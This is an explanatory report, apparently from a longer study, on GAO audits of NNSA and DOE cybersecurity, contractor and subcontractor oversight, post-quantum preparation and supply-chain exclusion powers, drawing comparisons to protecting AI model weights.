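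The officials also said they hoped GAO's report would help them get more money. That hope may be part of the reason NNSA agreed with all nine recommendations.

### Computers inside nuclear weapons

NNSA had made more progress with nuclear weapons IT, though it began that program a little later, in 2019. The Office of Defense Programs initially funded the work from its existing budget, borrowed staff from one of the sites and wrote a roadmap by July 2020. In October 2021, NNSA set up a division to manage the work. It then asked Congress for $48.9 million for fiscal year 2023 to prevent sabotage of the weapons and the facilities that design, build and test them.

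By March 2022, NNSA had fully implemented one practice for nuclear weapons IT, assigning roles. Officials told GAO that work on four others was under way. They had planned to finish the program that month, but hiring difficulties delayed the expected completion to 2024.

The remaining practice was a risk strategy, and NNSA and GAO disagreed about what counts as one. NNSA said that existing DOE orders, its own directives and the business rules of Defense Programs already covered it. GAO replied that, under NIST's guidance, policies can contribute to a strategy but are not enough to make one. The directives GAO checked did not describe how to assess cybersecurity risks, respond to them or deal with the supply chain. As with monitoring at Kansas City and Nevada, relevant documents existed, but GAO wanted a single one that someone could follow.

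### The 2023 follow-up on inventories

In June 2023, GAO published a second report on the two less developed environments. It found that NNSA had made little progress in listing the systems it needed to protect but, unlike the first report, gave no ratings. Allison Bawden, a GAO director, said on GAO's podcast that NNSA was "just at the beginning stages" of identifying the full range of systems at risk.

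For operational technology, NNSA had asked senior managers which capability at each site mattered most to its mission. At Y-12, for example, it was manufacturing and certifying weapon parts. Each site was then supposed to break that capability down into individual systems, assess the risks to each and decide what to do about them.

By May 2023, only Nevada had done all of this. Los Alamos and Y-12 had each finished assessing a selected system or component, but their reports identified risks and did not include ways to reduce them. Kansas City, Livermore, Pantex and Savannah River had started an assessment, and Sandia's had been delayed from May to about September. Most sites had begun with a single system or component, partly as a learning exercise. An assessment began with a three-day event at the site and could take up to a year. The sites could never cover hundreds of thousands of devices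 this way, though they may well get faster with practice. NNSA would have to sort the devices into groups or accept that it will never examine most of them closely.

The 2022 document ratings would not have predicted Nevada's lead, which is a reason to read them with caution. Nevada tied for the lowest score on monitoring strategy, yet it was the first site to finish the practical work on operational technology. However, the two results concern different kinds of systems, and Nevada may have had an easier set to analyze.

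NNSA had not formally defined "nuclear weapons IT," so it had no inventory of it and didn't know how many systems an inventory would contain. It planned to put the definition in the revised cybersecurity directive, so this work also had to wait for the directive. The missing inventory is less alarming because NNSA had detailed information on every component of every weapon, and its preliminary reviews found that the older designs generally contain little IT that is at risk. The newer designs are the greater concern.

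NNSA's own review in November 2021 also found considerable confusion about who was responsible for cybersecurity risks in weapons under development. In 2022, NNSA brought together experts from its offices, the sites and the Defense Department for four exercises, in which they followed a fictional weapon through its whole life and worked out who would be responsible for each risk. The exercises showed that NNSA lacked realistic models of how an enemy might attack its weapons through their software. NNSA was preparing one for outside review in June 2023. Such exercises are probably more useful than a complete set of documents, since they show people where their documents don't fit together.

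### How GAO closed the nine recommendations

Seven of the nine closures in GAO's online record rest at least partly on documents from 2024:

| What GAO asked NNSA to do | Main evidence for closing the recommendation |
|---|---|
| Finish the cybersecurity directive | The revised directive (September 2024) |
| Direct its own office and the contractors to complete their monitoring strategies, roles and risk strategies (three recommendations) | A revised program plan (May 2024), the directive and multi-year guidance (September 2024) |
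| Identify the resources needed for operational technology | A business case (February 2024) |
| Write a risk strategy for nuclear weapons IT | The strategy (September 2023) |
| Tell contractors that they must monitor subcontractors | Guidance (December 2022) and the directive |
| Judge contractors on that monitoring each year | Guidance (December 2022) |
| Require third-party validation of cybersecurity measures | The directive |

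The strategy for nuclear weapons IT is the clearest success. In early 2022, NNSA insisted that it already had a strategy, but by September 2023 it had written a new one. NNSA says in the new strategy that it prepared the document in response to GAO's recommendation.

GAO closed its recommendation on operational technology, but that recommendation was narrower than the original finding. GAO had found that NNSA fully met none of the six practices, but it asked NNSA only to work out what resources it would need to meet them. NNSA produced the business case more than five years after it began the program. Its officials also reported that they had brought a tool for monitoring this equipment, previously a pilot, into the agency's budget process. Among the nine closures, this tool comes closest to a change on a working network. GAO's explanation does not indicate that NNSA had finished listing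 its equipment or met the six practices.

GAO closed the three recommendations about strategies and roles because NNSA had directed its contractors to fill the gaps. In explaining the closures, GAO did not mention any new strategy from Kansas City or Nevada, or any new scoring of the seven contractors. The sites may have filled the gaps, since several had promised to do so during 2022, but the latest public ratings are from May of that year.

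The oddest closure is the one on third-party validation. A 2022 draft of the directive would have required contractors and subcontractors to get outside certification of their cybersecurity within 18 months. GAO explained the closure by citing the directive's requirement that federal security officials approve each contractor's program for monitoring subcontractors. It didn't mention outside certification, and approving a program doesn't verify that the contractor follows it.

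The closures were still reasonable. Repeatedly changing the requirements would be unfair, and NNSA ended up with a current directive, a plan for each environment and a written duty for contractors to fill the gaps that GAO found.

### Preparing for quantum computers

GAO used a similar method in *Quantum Computing* (2026), published on October 6, which covers DOE and 23 other large agencies. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break some of the encryption that agencies use to protect data and to check who is logging in. Nobody has built one yet, but most experts expect someone will, possibly as soon as the 2030s. Agencies can prepare by moving to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist such a machine. The move is already urgent for some data, because a spy can copy encrypted files today and store them until a quantum computer can decrypt them.

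GAO checked whether each of 24 agencies had listed its systems with vulnerable encryption, worked out the cost of replacing that encryption and tested the replacements. None fully addressed all three practices. Only one agency fully addressed any of them, according to FedScoop's *Work needed to fortify systems against quantum threats, watchdog says* (2026). Most agencies' lists left out some of their most important systems. The agencies lacked cryptography experts and automated tools, among other things, and officials at one large department said it had more than four million devices to cover.

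DOE's result is not public. GAO sent the full report to the government as a sensitive document in September 2025 and spent about a year preparing a public version. That version omits the agencies' names, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Quantum Homework Nobody Turned In* (2026), a post on a commentary site. Based on the totals, DOE fully addressed at most one of the three practices, and it very probably received recommendations, since GAO made them to 23 of the 24 agencies. Bureaucracy Times also reports that 23 agencies had done nothing about testing and that the other had only done some market research.

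These results are somewhat old, since GAO did the audit between February 2024 and September 2025. In June 2026, the president ordered agencies to move their most important systems to post-quantum cryptography by the end of 2030, according to GovCIO Media's *Quantum Executive Order Speeds Up Post-Quantum Cryptography Timelines*. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) then required each agency to write a plan for the move, with a deadline at the end of October, according to FedScoop. But OMB's *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) does not apply to national security systems, so the weapons laboratories' classified networks need plans under separate rules.

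Stored files are probably a smaller worry for model weights than for weapon designs, because a warhead design can stay secret and useful for decades, while a 2026 AI model may be badly out of date by the time anyone can decrypt a stolen copy. The threat to logins would be just as serious for both. An attacker with a quantum computer could pose as an authorized user and take the laboratory's current model.

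## Reviews of contracts: who checks contractors and subcontractors

Some of the sensitive information that NNSA's contractors must protect is stored on other companies' computers. NNSA leaves it to the contractors to check those companies. For the second half of its 2022 audit, GAO read all seven contracts and asked the contractors how they were doing these checks, and three said the checks weren't their responsibility.

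Comparing contracts with interviews can reveal that two parties disagree about what they signed, which a network test would not show. But GAO's method did not include examining any subcontractor's computers, so the results show who was checking the subcontractors but not how secure they were.

### What the seven contractors said

The duty came from the contractor attachment to NNSA's 2017 cybersecurity directive. All seven contracts included this attachment, which required contractors to ensure that their subcontractors complied with NNSA's cybersecurity requirements. GAO read this as a duty to monitor subcontractors. The contractors could argue that the cybersecurity clauses in their subcontracts were enough to "ensure" compliance, but GAO's reading seems better, since a clause does little to ensure compliance if nobody checks that it is followed.

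The Kansas City contractor said that its contract did not require it to oversee subcontractors' cybersecurity practices. It added that NNSA controls the site's budget tightly, so the site has to choose which risks to spend money on, and it concentrated on protecting NNSA's systems. The senior NNSA information system official at the site makes or takes part in these choices, so a federal official may well have known about the gap in oversight and accepted it.

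Los Alamos denied that it had this duty but did some of the work anyway. It asked subcontractors for their security plans and interviewed them about their security. It said that it lacked the resources to check every vendor, so it tried to start with subcontracts that gave access to classified networks or sensitive information. That priority is sensible, but a security plan is only the subcontractor's own account of its security.

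The Nevada contractor said it did not need to actively check subcontractors, because they had to use the site's own systems for any work with sensitive federal information. In principle this is a good argument, since the security of a subcontractor's office computers matters much less if the information never leaves the site's network. A laboratory could protect model weights similarly by letting outside firms log in to work on a model without giving them a copy. But the Nevada site's cybersecurity plan did not mention the practice. The contractor said that other documents covered it but did not provide them, and GAO could not confirm that NNSA had accepted the arrangement.

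Other sites did more. The contractor for Sandia and the one for Pantex and Y-12 told GAO that they monitored subcontractors frequently or were setting up a process to do so. GAO described the two together, so it isn't clear which had already started. Livermore's contractor checked subcontractors every year, or at another set interval for some services, and planned to add more checks. GAO did not describe the practice at Savannah River.

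NNSA also seems to have had limited knowledge of who the subcontractors were. In August 2021, it identified 12 that had supplied IT-related goods and services in fiscal year 2020, but all 12 worked for the contractor that runs Pantex and Y-12.

### The missing incentive

NNSA gave its contractors little financial reason to check their subcontractors' cybersecurity. GAO's *Department of Energy Contracting* (2019) examined DOE's 24 largest contracts in fiscal year 2016, including those for the weapons sites. The contractors passed about $6.9 billion of the $23.6 billion to thousands of subcontractors. Of the 24 annual plans for evaluating the contractors, 21 had no explicit criterion for how well they managed subcontractors. The other three had general criteria for managing subcontractors, but none specific to cybersecurity.

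DOE officials told GAO that such criteria were unnecessary because a contractor is responsible for all the work in its contract, whoever performs it. They expected any problems a subcontractor caused with scope, schedule or cost to show up under the plan's goal for business operations. This works tolerably well for a building project, where delays are easy to see, but it can miss a subcontractor that has poor computer security and still delivers on time and within budget.

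Federal staff saw few subcontracts before the contractors signed them. DOE's local offices review subcontracts above a certain value in advance, and at the weapons sites in 2016 the threshold for one common type ranged from $5 million to $20 million. The Kansas City office estimated that it did four of these reviews a year. At the Hanford site in Washington State, DOE temporarily lost confidence in one contractor's purchasing system and lowered the threshold from $25 million to $250,000. In three months, the local office reviewed 48 subcontracts it would not otherwise have looked at. The reviews mainly cover prices and conflicts of interest, so they might not catch poor cybersecurity. But with thresholds in the millions, a small software firm could easily start work at a weapons site without any federal official having read its contract.

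GAO recommended that DOE require its contracting officers to assess, where appropriate, how contractors manage subcontractors. DOE partly agreed, and in January 2021 it added guidance to a manual for contracting officers. GAO closed the recommendation as implemented. In April 2022, DOE still maintained that contracting officers had enough guidance to decide whether to include subcontractor management in an evaluation.

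NNSA handled the cybersecurity question worse. In March 2021, its officials confirmed to GAO that they did not assess how contractors oversaw subcontractors' cybersecurity. At a later meeting, a senior official said NNSA would start doing so immediately. In January 2022, officials in the responsible office could not say whether NNSA had started, and they produced no document showing a new criterion. They now argued that the existing criteria were sufficient, because NNSA already evaluated whether contractors delivered efficient, effective and responsive IT systems and cybersecurity.

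A new criterion might have affected pay only modestly. GAO found that over about a decade ending in 2016, DOE generally gave its M&O contractors high ratings and awarded them more than 90 percent of the available performance incentives. A contractor could neglect one item in a long evaluation and still expect most of its fee. But with a written criterion, the contractors at Kansas City, Los Alamos and Nevada would at least have known that NNSA thought they had the duty.

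### The attack on Sol Oriens

In May 2021, two months after NNSA officials confirmed the gap, a ransomware attack hit Sol Oriens, a technology research company and subcontractor to one of NNSA's contractors. According to media reports that GAO cites, invoices for NNSA contracts and descriptions of research projects managed by defense and energy contractors became public. The company said it had no current indication that the incident involved classified or critical security-related information.

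GAO did not name the contractor that had hired Sol Oriens or say whether that contractor had ever checked the company's security. The case still shows the limits of each site's approach:

- Kansas City concentrated on NNSA's own systems, which does little for files on a subcontractor's computers.
- Nevada kept sensitive work on the site's network, but a company will normally keep its invoices on its own machines.
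- Los Alamos started with subcontracts involving classified networks or sensitive information, so a firm with apparently ordinary business records might have had to wait a long time for a check.
- Livermore's annual checks might have found a weakness in time, but a firm can pass a check in January and still lose its files in May.

The damage at Sol Oriens seems to have been modest. An adversary can use invoices and project descriptions to learn who works on what and choose the next target, but not to learn how to build a weapon. If a subcontractor held a complete copy of a model's weights, one such break-in could give the thief the whole model.

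### What changed between 2022 and 2024

In December 2022, three months after GAO published its audit, NNSA clarified in its cybersecurity guidance for fiscal year 2023 that contractors were responsible for validating their subcontractors' compliance. The September 2024 directive requires an approved monitoring program and requires NNSA's annual evaluations of contractors to cover this oversight. A contractor with the new directive in its contract cannot plausibly deny that it has a duty to monitor its subcontractors.

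The evaluations changed in two steps. The December 2022 guidance supplied details for a broad statement in NNSA's evaluation process, and GAO accepted that as the performance criterion it had asked for. Officials had argued in January 2022 that a broad criterion was enough, and the new approach differed little from that position, except that the details now mentioned subcontractors. The 2024 directive is firmer because it makes the subject a required part of the evaluation.

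Money is still a problem. Los Alamos said in 2022 that it couldn't afford to check every vendor, and clarifying the duty does not by itself fund more inspectors. The directive allows a "risk managed approach", so a contractor can check some firms lightly, which is hard to avoid when it has thousands of subcontractors.

NNSA had considered a way to share the work. Its April 2022 draft directive proposed an outside certification that would have included a Defense Department standard, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification. A subcontractor could then presumably have shown the same certificate to every site. But this depended on the Defense Department's program, and the department had not included the standard in any purchases in fiscal year 2021, despite planning to try it in up to 15.

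### How a contractor assurance system works

Checking subcontractors is one part of a contractor's larger job of checking itself. DOE requires the contractor assurance system to cover cybersecurity, along with safety, physical security and emergency management. The contractor can design the system as it likes, provided that it includes six required elements: self-assessments, a system for managing issues, continuous improvement, performance measures, timely communication with the contracting officer, and a way to validate that the system works. In practice, the process goes roughly like this:

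1. The contractor writes a description of its system and submits it to the contracting officer for approval, typically within 60 to 180 days of winning the contract.
2. It assesses its own work, paying particular attention to activities where a failure would have serious consequences.
3. It records the problems it finds and ranks them by significance. A higher rank usually means more attention from managers and a deeper analysis of the cause.
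4. It corrects each problem, closes the issue and uses what it has learned to plan later work.
5. It measures its performance against targets and reports to the federal field office.
6. The field office decides how far it can trust this information and adjusts its own inspections.

Under a 2011 NNSA policy, field offices were to decide how much to rely on a contractor's own information by considering the risk of the activity, the maturity of the contractor's system and the contractor's past performance. For low-risk work under a good system, a field office could rely mainly on the contractor's information, for example by reading its reports of workplace accidents. For high-risk work, the field office was supposed to inspect the workplace itself. For a computer network, the equivalent choice would be between reading the contractor's statistics on software updates and scanning the servers.

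### GAO's 2026 review of three cleanup contracts

GAO's *DOE Contracting* (August 2026) has the most detailed recent evidence on these systems. It covers nuclear cleanup contracts, not computer security, and its examples are about radiation, training and work planning. GAO examined one contract each at Hanford, the Idaho National Laboratory and Los Alamos, worth between about $2 billion and $10 billion. All three belong to DOE's Office of Environmental Management, and the Los Alamos cleanup contractor, N3B, is not the company that runs the weapons laboratory. GAO did not choose the contracts as a representative sample, so other sites may be better or worse.

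GAO read the contracts, the contractors' descriptions of their systems, and evaluations by the contractors and federal staff. It also interviewed both groups and visited Idaho. The latest available statements on whether the systems were effective covered 2021 and 2022. The Hanford and Idaho field offices said their contractors' systems were effective, while the Los Alamos office listed concerns without reaching a conclusion. None of the three offices defined "effective" or said how they would measure it, and DOE's order doesn't define it either.

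The evidence did not fit well with the favorable conclusions:

- **Hanford:** The contractor reviewed 33 issues from its two most serious categories and found that it had improperly closed and poorly documented 13 of them.
- **Idaho:** The contractor recorded 15 radiological events in eight months. In some of them, workers had not worn radiation monitors or had ignored the boundaries of controlled areas.
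- **Los Alamos:** A review that N3B's senior managers requested in 2023 found that staff were reluctant to record issues and that managers pressed them to rank issues as minor. That year, N3B also discovered that people were doing jobs they weren't properly qualified for, including handling nuclear materials. The resulting stop-work order delayed waste disposal and cleanup by 90 days.

Idaho's 15 events took place in 2024 and 2025, so they don't prove that the field office was wrong about 2022. But the office's statement for 2022 already mentioned a serious violation of the rules for controlling hazardous energy. An Idaho official told GAO that the later events could count in the system's favor, because it had exposed a trend, or against it, because it had done so only after 15 events. GAO's point was that nobody can settle this without first deciding what an effective system would do.

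Headquarters was poorly placed to notice any of this. It had not done its planned assessments of field offices since 2020. It was tracking 64 issues from 2024 and 2025 across all its cleanup sites, while the Hanford contractor alone had identified 2,734 in fiscal year 2024. Headquarters officials could not explain how they had chosen the issues they tracked, though it could be right for them to track only a few serious ones. They did not know about the 15 events in Idaho, although the field office said it had included them in a quarterly report to headquarters. Comparing sites was also hard because they ranked issues differently. Idaho's contractor used five levels of significance and its field office three. Hanford's field office had introduced common terms for its several contractors in 2022, and its officials said they could now compare them.

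GAO found no sign that any of the three contractors had lost money because of a weak assurance system, and none of the contracting officers recalled lowering a rating for that reason. At Los Alamos, the fee documents for fiscal year 2023 listed better participation in the system as a strength. That same year, N3B's own review found that managers had not adequately embraced the system. Both findings could be correct, since a poor system can improve and still be poor, but N3B would have learned only about the improvement from its fee.

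A March 2026 survey by the Energy Facility Contractors Group, an association of DOE contractors, found a similar difference in outlook. Most contractor respondents (62 percent) called their systems effective, while most DOE respondents (67 percent) called them only somewhat effective. The survey had 37 responses from contractors and 24 from DOE, so these figures are rough.

GAO recommended that the Office of Environmental Management define effectiveness and set measurable criteria, decide how headquarters will use information from the systems, carry out its assessments of field offices, and put clear expectations and consequences into contracts. DOE agreed with all four recommendations and promised specific criteria, standard terms and a review of its contracts. In 2022, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal safety body, had already reported that DOE was relying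 on these systems without good evidence that they were reliable. DOE had agreed that it should develop updated criteria, but in January 2026 officials at the office's headquarters knew of no concrete action to do so.

### NNSA's earlier trouble with the same systems

GAO's *NNSA Contractor Assurance Systems* (2015) describes much the same problem at the weapons sites. NNSA's 2011 policy required field offices to judge the maturity of a contractor's system but gave no method for doing so. Two chapters of the policy were still placeholders. Five of the seven field offices reported having complete procedures for judging maturity, but their rating scales differed. Officials at another office said they relied on the contractor to assess its own system's maturity.

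The policy also called for hands-on oversight of high-risk activities such as security, however good the contractor's system was. Yet three of the seven offices told GAO they relied significantly on contractors' systems to oversee security. GAO's survey did not separate the most dangerous security work from the rest, so some of that reliance may have been reasonable.

NNSA checked contractors' systems through affirmation reviews, in which a federal team visited a site and judged both the contractor's system and the field office's oversight. The teams approved all three sites they reviewed, including Y-12 shortly before intruders broke into it in 2012. NNSA concluded that the teams had focused on whether a system existed and covered the required topics, and had not paid enough attention to whether it worked. It then stopped the reviews without replacing them. In 2013, the DOE Office of Inspector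 General reported that an NNSA headquarters official considered the systems at Y-12 and Sandia "highly performing." The inspector general concluded that both needed improvement.

NNSA has since done more than the cleanup office to fix this, at least on paper. It began peer reviews of its field offices and had completed three by the spring of 2018. In December 2024, it revised its policy to describe how to assess risk, maturity and past performance, as GAO had recommended nine and a half years earlier. The 2026 findings that effectiveness was undefined therefore may not apply to the weapons sites today. But the policy is fairly new, and GAO's closing notes describe what it covers but not how well the field offices have applied it.

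### The case for self-assessment

Supporters of self-assessment argue that it draws on contractors' knowledge of their own equipment, costs less, and avoids duplicate inspections. In an early directive on assurance systems, NNSA (2008) said that combining these systems with focused federal oversight allows "efficient use of personnel and budgets."

The argument from expertise holds up better than GAO's criticism might suggest. Much of the worst evidence in the 2026 review came from the contractors. Hanford's contractor found issues it had closed badly, Idaho's recorded the radiological events, and N3B discovered its own training failure. A visiting federal inspector might have missed all three. But the evidence on how contractors handle problems after they are found is much less encouraging. In 2024, DOE's Office of Enterprise Assessments reported that contractors had inadequately managed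 25 percent of a representative sample of about 4,000 safety issues at nine sites. Four contractors had labeled hundreds of failures to meet requirements as optional improvements or suggestions, so they acted late or not at all.

Some of these may be honest mistakes, but officials told GAO that contractors have an interest in presenting favorable numbers and may leave out unfavorable ones. One field office described a contractor that ranked an issue lower than officials thought it deserved, which would have let the contractor avoid a deeper analysis. The same office had also seen a different contractor rank an issue too high and waste effort on it.

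The best example of cost savings is Kansas City, where GAO describes reforms that replaced some DOE requirements with industry standards and had federal staff rely on the contractor's performance data for lower-risk activities. A 2008 DOE review credited the reforms with saving nearly $14 million, though it's hard to say how much of this came from self-assessment. Kansas City makes electronic and other nonnuclear parts, and many other sites do more dangerous work. NNSA later considered adopting industry standards at all its sites and, according to GAO, concluded that this was not suitable for nuclear and other high-hazard operations. Guarding model weights involves no radiation, but the harm a failure could cause makes it a poor candidate for low-risk treatment.

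The complaint about duplicated inspections also has some support. In 2013, the National Research Council and the National Academy of Public Administration raised concerns that federal oversight of the weapons laboratories was excessive and that burdensome safety and security rules were harming their science. But the cleanup office's headquarters had not carried out its planned assessments for years, so there was little duplication there. Its officials expect to rely even more on contractors' systems because the office is short of staff.

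A reasonable compromise would be for contractors to do most of the searching for problems while federal staff check how they rank and close the ones they find. This need not take many people. A review of 33 issues at Hanford was enough to reveal a serious problem, and a field office could do a similar review every few months. These reviews would miss problems that nobody records, however, which could easily include problems with subcontractors' cybersecurity. Under NNSA's 2011 policy, contractors were supposed to include subcontractors in their regular self-assessments. A decade later, the Kansas City contractor said it had no duty to oversee its subcontractors' cybersecurity, so its assurance system would probably have produced little information about it, even if run honestly.

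## Supply-chain risk and a procurement power left unused

In December 2013, Congress let the Secretary of Energy exclude a supplier from nuclear weapons work without telling the company why. This enhanced procurement authority is most useful when the evidence against a supplier comes from secret intelligence. GAO reviewed it in 2016, 2018 and 2019 and found each time that DOE had never used it, and no use has become public since. The subcontractor checks in GAO's 2022 audit mainly concerned companies that might be careless with NNSA's secrets, while the procurement authority is meant for suppliers that an adversary could use to get into a system. For model weights, such a supplier might be a company whose software runs on the computers that hold them.

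### What the Secretary may do

The law defines supply-chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage certain systems or the items bought for them, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise undermine them, according to the text in PolicyRisk's *Enhanced Procurement Authority to Manage Supply Chain Risk*. The tampering can happen at any stage from design to maintenance, but it must be meant to spy on the system, disrupt it or degrade it. The definition doesn't obviously include stealing files from a supplier's own computers, as happened at Sol Oriens.

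The law covers nuclear weapons and their parts, the items used to design, build and maintain them, some nonproliferation work, and national security systems. DOE counts all its classified systems as national security systems, so the Secretary could exclude a supplier to a classified supercomputer that held model weights. This power would not normally cover the unclassified supercomputers at Oak Ridge or Argonne.

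In a particular purchase, the Secretary may reject a company that fails supply-chain requirements or scores badly on supply-chain risk when DOE compares bids. The Secretary may also refuse to let a contractor hire a particular subcontractor, or order the contractor to leave that company out. The process has four steps:

1. Officials report the risk, and the Secretary obtains an assessment showing that it is significant. The law does not define "significant".
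2. The Secretary determines in writing that national security requires the exclusion and that no milder way of reducing the risk is reasonably available. To keep the reasons secret, the Secretary must also find that revealing them would be the greater risk to national security.
3. Within seven days, the Secretary notifies the relevant committees of Congress, summarizing the risk assessment and explaining why lesser measures would not work.
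4. The Secretary carries out the exclusion and warns other federal agencies that might face the same risk.

The supplier cannot challenge the decision in federal court.

### GAO's reviews of 2016, 2018 and 2019

GAO's auditors read DOE and NNSA guidance for *Nuclear Supply Chain* (2016), interviewed officials and representatives of six contractors, and visited Sandia and Kansas City. Kansas City made or bought more than 100,000 parts a year and got about 70 percent of its nonnuclear components from outside suppliers. GAO found that DOE had not used the procurement power by May 2016 and had no process for collecting the information a Secretary would need to use it. Officials expected the power to be useful only infrequently but had not studied the question.

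They had reason to think so. The M&O contractors do most of the buying, and because they are not federal agencies, they can generally reject a supplier without disclosing a security concern. They can also end a subcontract at any time without giving a reason, though they usually owe the supplier some compensation. If DOE's intelligence office learned that a supplier was connected to an adversary, it could tell the contractor, which could quietly choose another supplier.

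GAO recommended that NNSA assess when the power might be useful and, if it found such cases, create a process for using it. NNSA agreed and promised the assessment by the end of 2016, but said use of the power "should be rare."

The assessment was still unfinished when GAO published *Nuclear Supply Chain* (2018). By then, NNSA had considered using the power once, against a supplier of information security products that it believed a foreign government had compromised. In September 2017, before NNSA decided, the Department of Homeland Security ordered all civilian agencies to remove the products, and Congress then banned them across the government. GAO did not name the supplier, but the order concerned Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company.

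Officials also described possible uses in NNSA's direct purchases of supplies, which made up less than 10 percent of its budget. For example, NNSA installs radiation monitors at foreign borders, and some of those contracts require local vendors. A federal agency has less freedom than a contractor to reject a supplier quietly, and the other tools have drawbacks too:

| Tool | Who uses it | Main limitation |
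|---|---|---|
| Approved supplier lists | Contractors | They check ownership using public data |
| Counterintelligence evaluation | DOE's intelligence office | It follows only after someone identifies a possible foreign link |
| Rule that suppliers must be "responsible" | Federal buyers | NNSA would probably have to give its reasons, and the supplier could protest |
| Suspension or debarment | Federal agencies | These usually rely on public facts, such as an indictment, and the supplier can go to court |
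| Enhanced procurement authority (before 2021) | Secretary of Energy | It required the Secretary's approval and covered one purchase at a time |

GAO's *Nuclear Supply Chain* (2019) describes a new worry among NNSA officials, who told GAO that certain software companies had ties to foreign countries of concern and that vulnerabilities in the companies' products could allow unauthorized access to sensitive information. Model weights face a quite similar danger. Yet NNSA said it was unlikely to use the procurement power.

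One senior procurement official estimated that an exclusion could take six months or longer, because many senior people would have to review the case before it reached the Secretary. Even then, the company would keep its existing contracts and could compete for others. NNSA was looking for another way to deal with the software companies, but GAO did not report whether it found one.

NNSA wanted Congress to let a lower-ranking official approve exclusions and to let one exclusion cover several contracts. It had put these suggestions in the overdue assessment, which it now expected to finish by the end of 2019. GAO recommended that DOE promptly tell Congress about these suggested changes.

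### The 2021 changes and what followed

NNSA sent its suggestions to the Senate Armed Services Committee in March 2020, and Congress amended the law in January 2021. GAO then closed its 2019 recommendation as implemented. The Secretary may now delegate the power to NNSA's administrator or, for the rest of DOE, to the department's senior procurement executive. DOE can also bar a supplier from all new contracts and subcontracts related to the covered systems for up to two years. The ban still doesn't remove the supplier from existing contracts, which was part of NNSA's complaint.

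The power lapsed in June 2018, and Congress revived it that August. It now runs until December 31, 2028. The amendment history in Counsel Stack's *Enhanced procurement authority to manage supply chain risk*, a page in a legal database, also shows that in December 2019 Congress ended GAO's duty to review the power. GAO's regular reviews therefore stopped just before the power became easier to use.

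GAO closed its 2016 recommendation as not implemented. NNSA had told GAO that it had identified no specific circumstances since August 2016 that would warrant using the power, and that it planned no further action unless such circumstances arose. That is hard to reconcile with its officials' descriptions, in 2018 and 2019, of a compromised supplier and a group of worrying software companies. NNSA may have meant that other measures had dealt with both, but GAO's explanation of the closure mentions neither case.

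DOE has since created some of the process that GAO found missing in 2016. Its *Chief Information Officer's Supply Chain Risk Management Program* (2021), a letter to contracting officers amended in October 2022, explains how to gather evidence about a supplier. A rapid assessment gives a product or vendor a preliminary risk score, and a deeper one uses detailed questionnaires. The letter also provides a contract clause that officers must include if they expect to use the power against subcontractors. It recommends getting the agreement of government lawyers before using the power, because its use is "tantamount to a national security finding."

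The same letter describes a separate power, created by a 2018 law, to exclude suppliers of information technology. This power is not limited to national security systems, so DOE could use it to protect model weights at an open science laboratory. The law's definition of supply-chain risk also includes the risk that someone will "extract data." According to CustomsMobile's *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks*, the head of the department can normally act only after a joint recommendation from its chief acquisition officer and chief information officer, with an exception for urgent national security needs.

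DOE may have used its own power in secret, since the Secretary can withhold the reasons for an exclusion and send Congress a classified notice.

### The Pentagon's use of similar powers

The Defense Department has a similar power, which the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) describes as specific to the Pentagon and limited to purchases involving national security systems. In 2026, the department used both this power and the government-wide technology power that DOE shares against Anthropic, the American AI company that makes Claude.

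The two sides had disagreed over Anthropic's request to rule out using its models for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026), the Defense Secretary announced the designation on February 27, and by March 9 Anthropic was challenging it in two courts. In August, a federal judge in California struck down the designation made under the Pentagon's own power, partly because it violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. In September, a federal appeals court upheld the one made under the government-wide power.

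*Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reports that NNSA had been working with Anthropic on a tool to detect attempts to misuse nuclear knowledge obtained through AI. An NNSA spokesperson said DOE was reviewing its Anthropic contracts because the president had directed it to, and did not cite any procurement power.

This case suggests that a department head who wants an exclusion quickly can get one in less than six months. It also shows that a rushed exclusion may not survive in court, although DOE's own power has stronger protection from judicial review. The case is poor evidence of how well these powers work against sabotage, because the dispute began over terms of use.

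### Shortages of suppliers

A supply chain can fail without an adversary tampering with it. In its March 2025 report on the companies, facilities and workers that NNSA depends on, GAO focused mostly on shortages. NNSA officials listed the availability of equipment and materials, changes in regulation, and reliance on foreign minerals among their main risks, and such problems can delay a weapons program.

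NNSA leaves most of the work of managing supply-chain risk to its contractors and at least 80 working groups. They use commercial software to check on suppliers, track risks over time and warn of likely disruptions. A contractor can adjust its orders, help a supplier expand or look for another supplier. NNSA itself did not rank the risks across its sites, but it was developing a system to do so.

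GAO interviewed seven of the working groups and two contractors, and compared what officials said with NNSA's annual plan for the weapons stockpile. Officials described eight risks as priorities. NNSA mentioned four of them in its plan for fiscal year 2024 and seven in the next year's plan, but didn't call any of them a priority in either. GAO recommended that NNSA report its main risks clearly and tell Congress whether it needs more money or legal powers to address them. NNSA agreed in principle with the first recommendation and agreed with the second.

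Shortages also make it harder to exclude a suspicious supplier. If only one company makes an essential part, a contractor may decide, in consultation with NNSA, to accept the risk of buying from it. The power to exclude that company secretly is of little use without an alternative. The same problem could arise with AI hardware, since few companies make the most advanced chips.

NNSA has been much readier to use special powers to deal with shortages. In fiscal year 2023, it used the Defense Production Act, which lets the government move its orders ahead of other customers', to prioritize more than 100,000 purchase orders worth over $4 billion. The two powers aren't entirely comparable, because asking for faster delivery is routine and excluding a company is drastic. Shortages are also easier to notice, since a missing part holds up work while a tampered one may seem to function normally.

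### DOE's checks on technology suppliers

Before Congress created the procurement power in 2013, GAO had found that the departments of Energy, Homeland Security and Justice had not done enough to address supply-chain risks to their own systems, according to Federal News Network's *Three agencies fall short in assessing IT supply chain risks* (2012).

GAO's *Information Technology* (2020) looked at 23 civilian agencies, including DOE. GAO compared each agency's documents with seven basic practices from NIST guidance for managing supply-chain risk. These included putting an executive in charge, reviewing potential suppliers and checking for counterfeit products before using them. Fourteen agencies had implemented none of the practices, and no agency had fully implemented all seven. GAO made 145 recommendations.

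DOE's result is not public because GAO replaced the agencies' names with random numbers. DOE must have fallen short on at least one practice, but the published totals do not show whether it was among the 14 agencies that had none of the practices in place, or how many of the recommendations it has since carried out.

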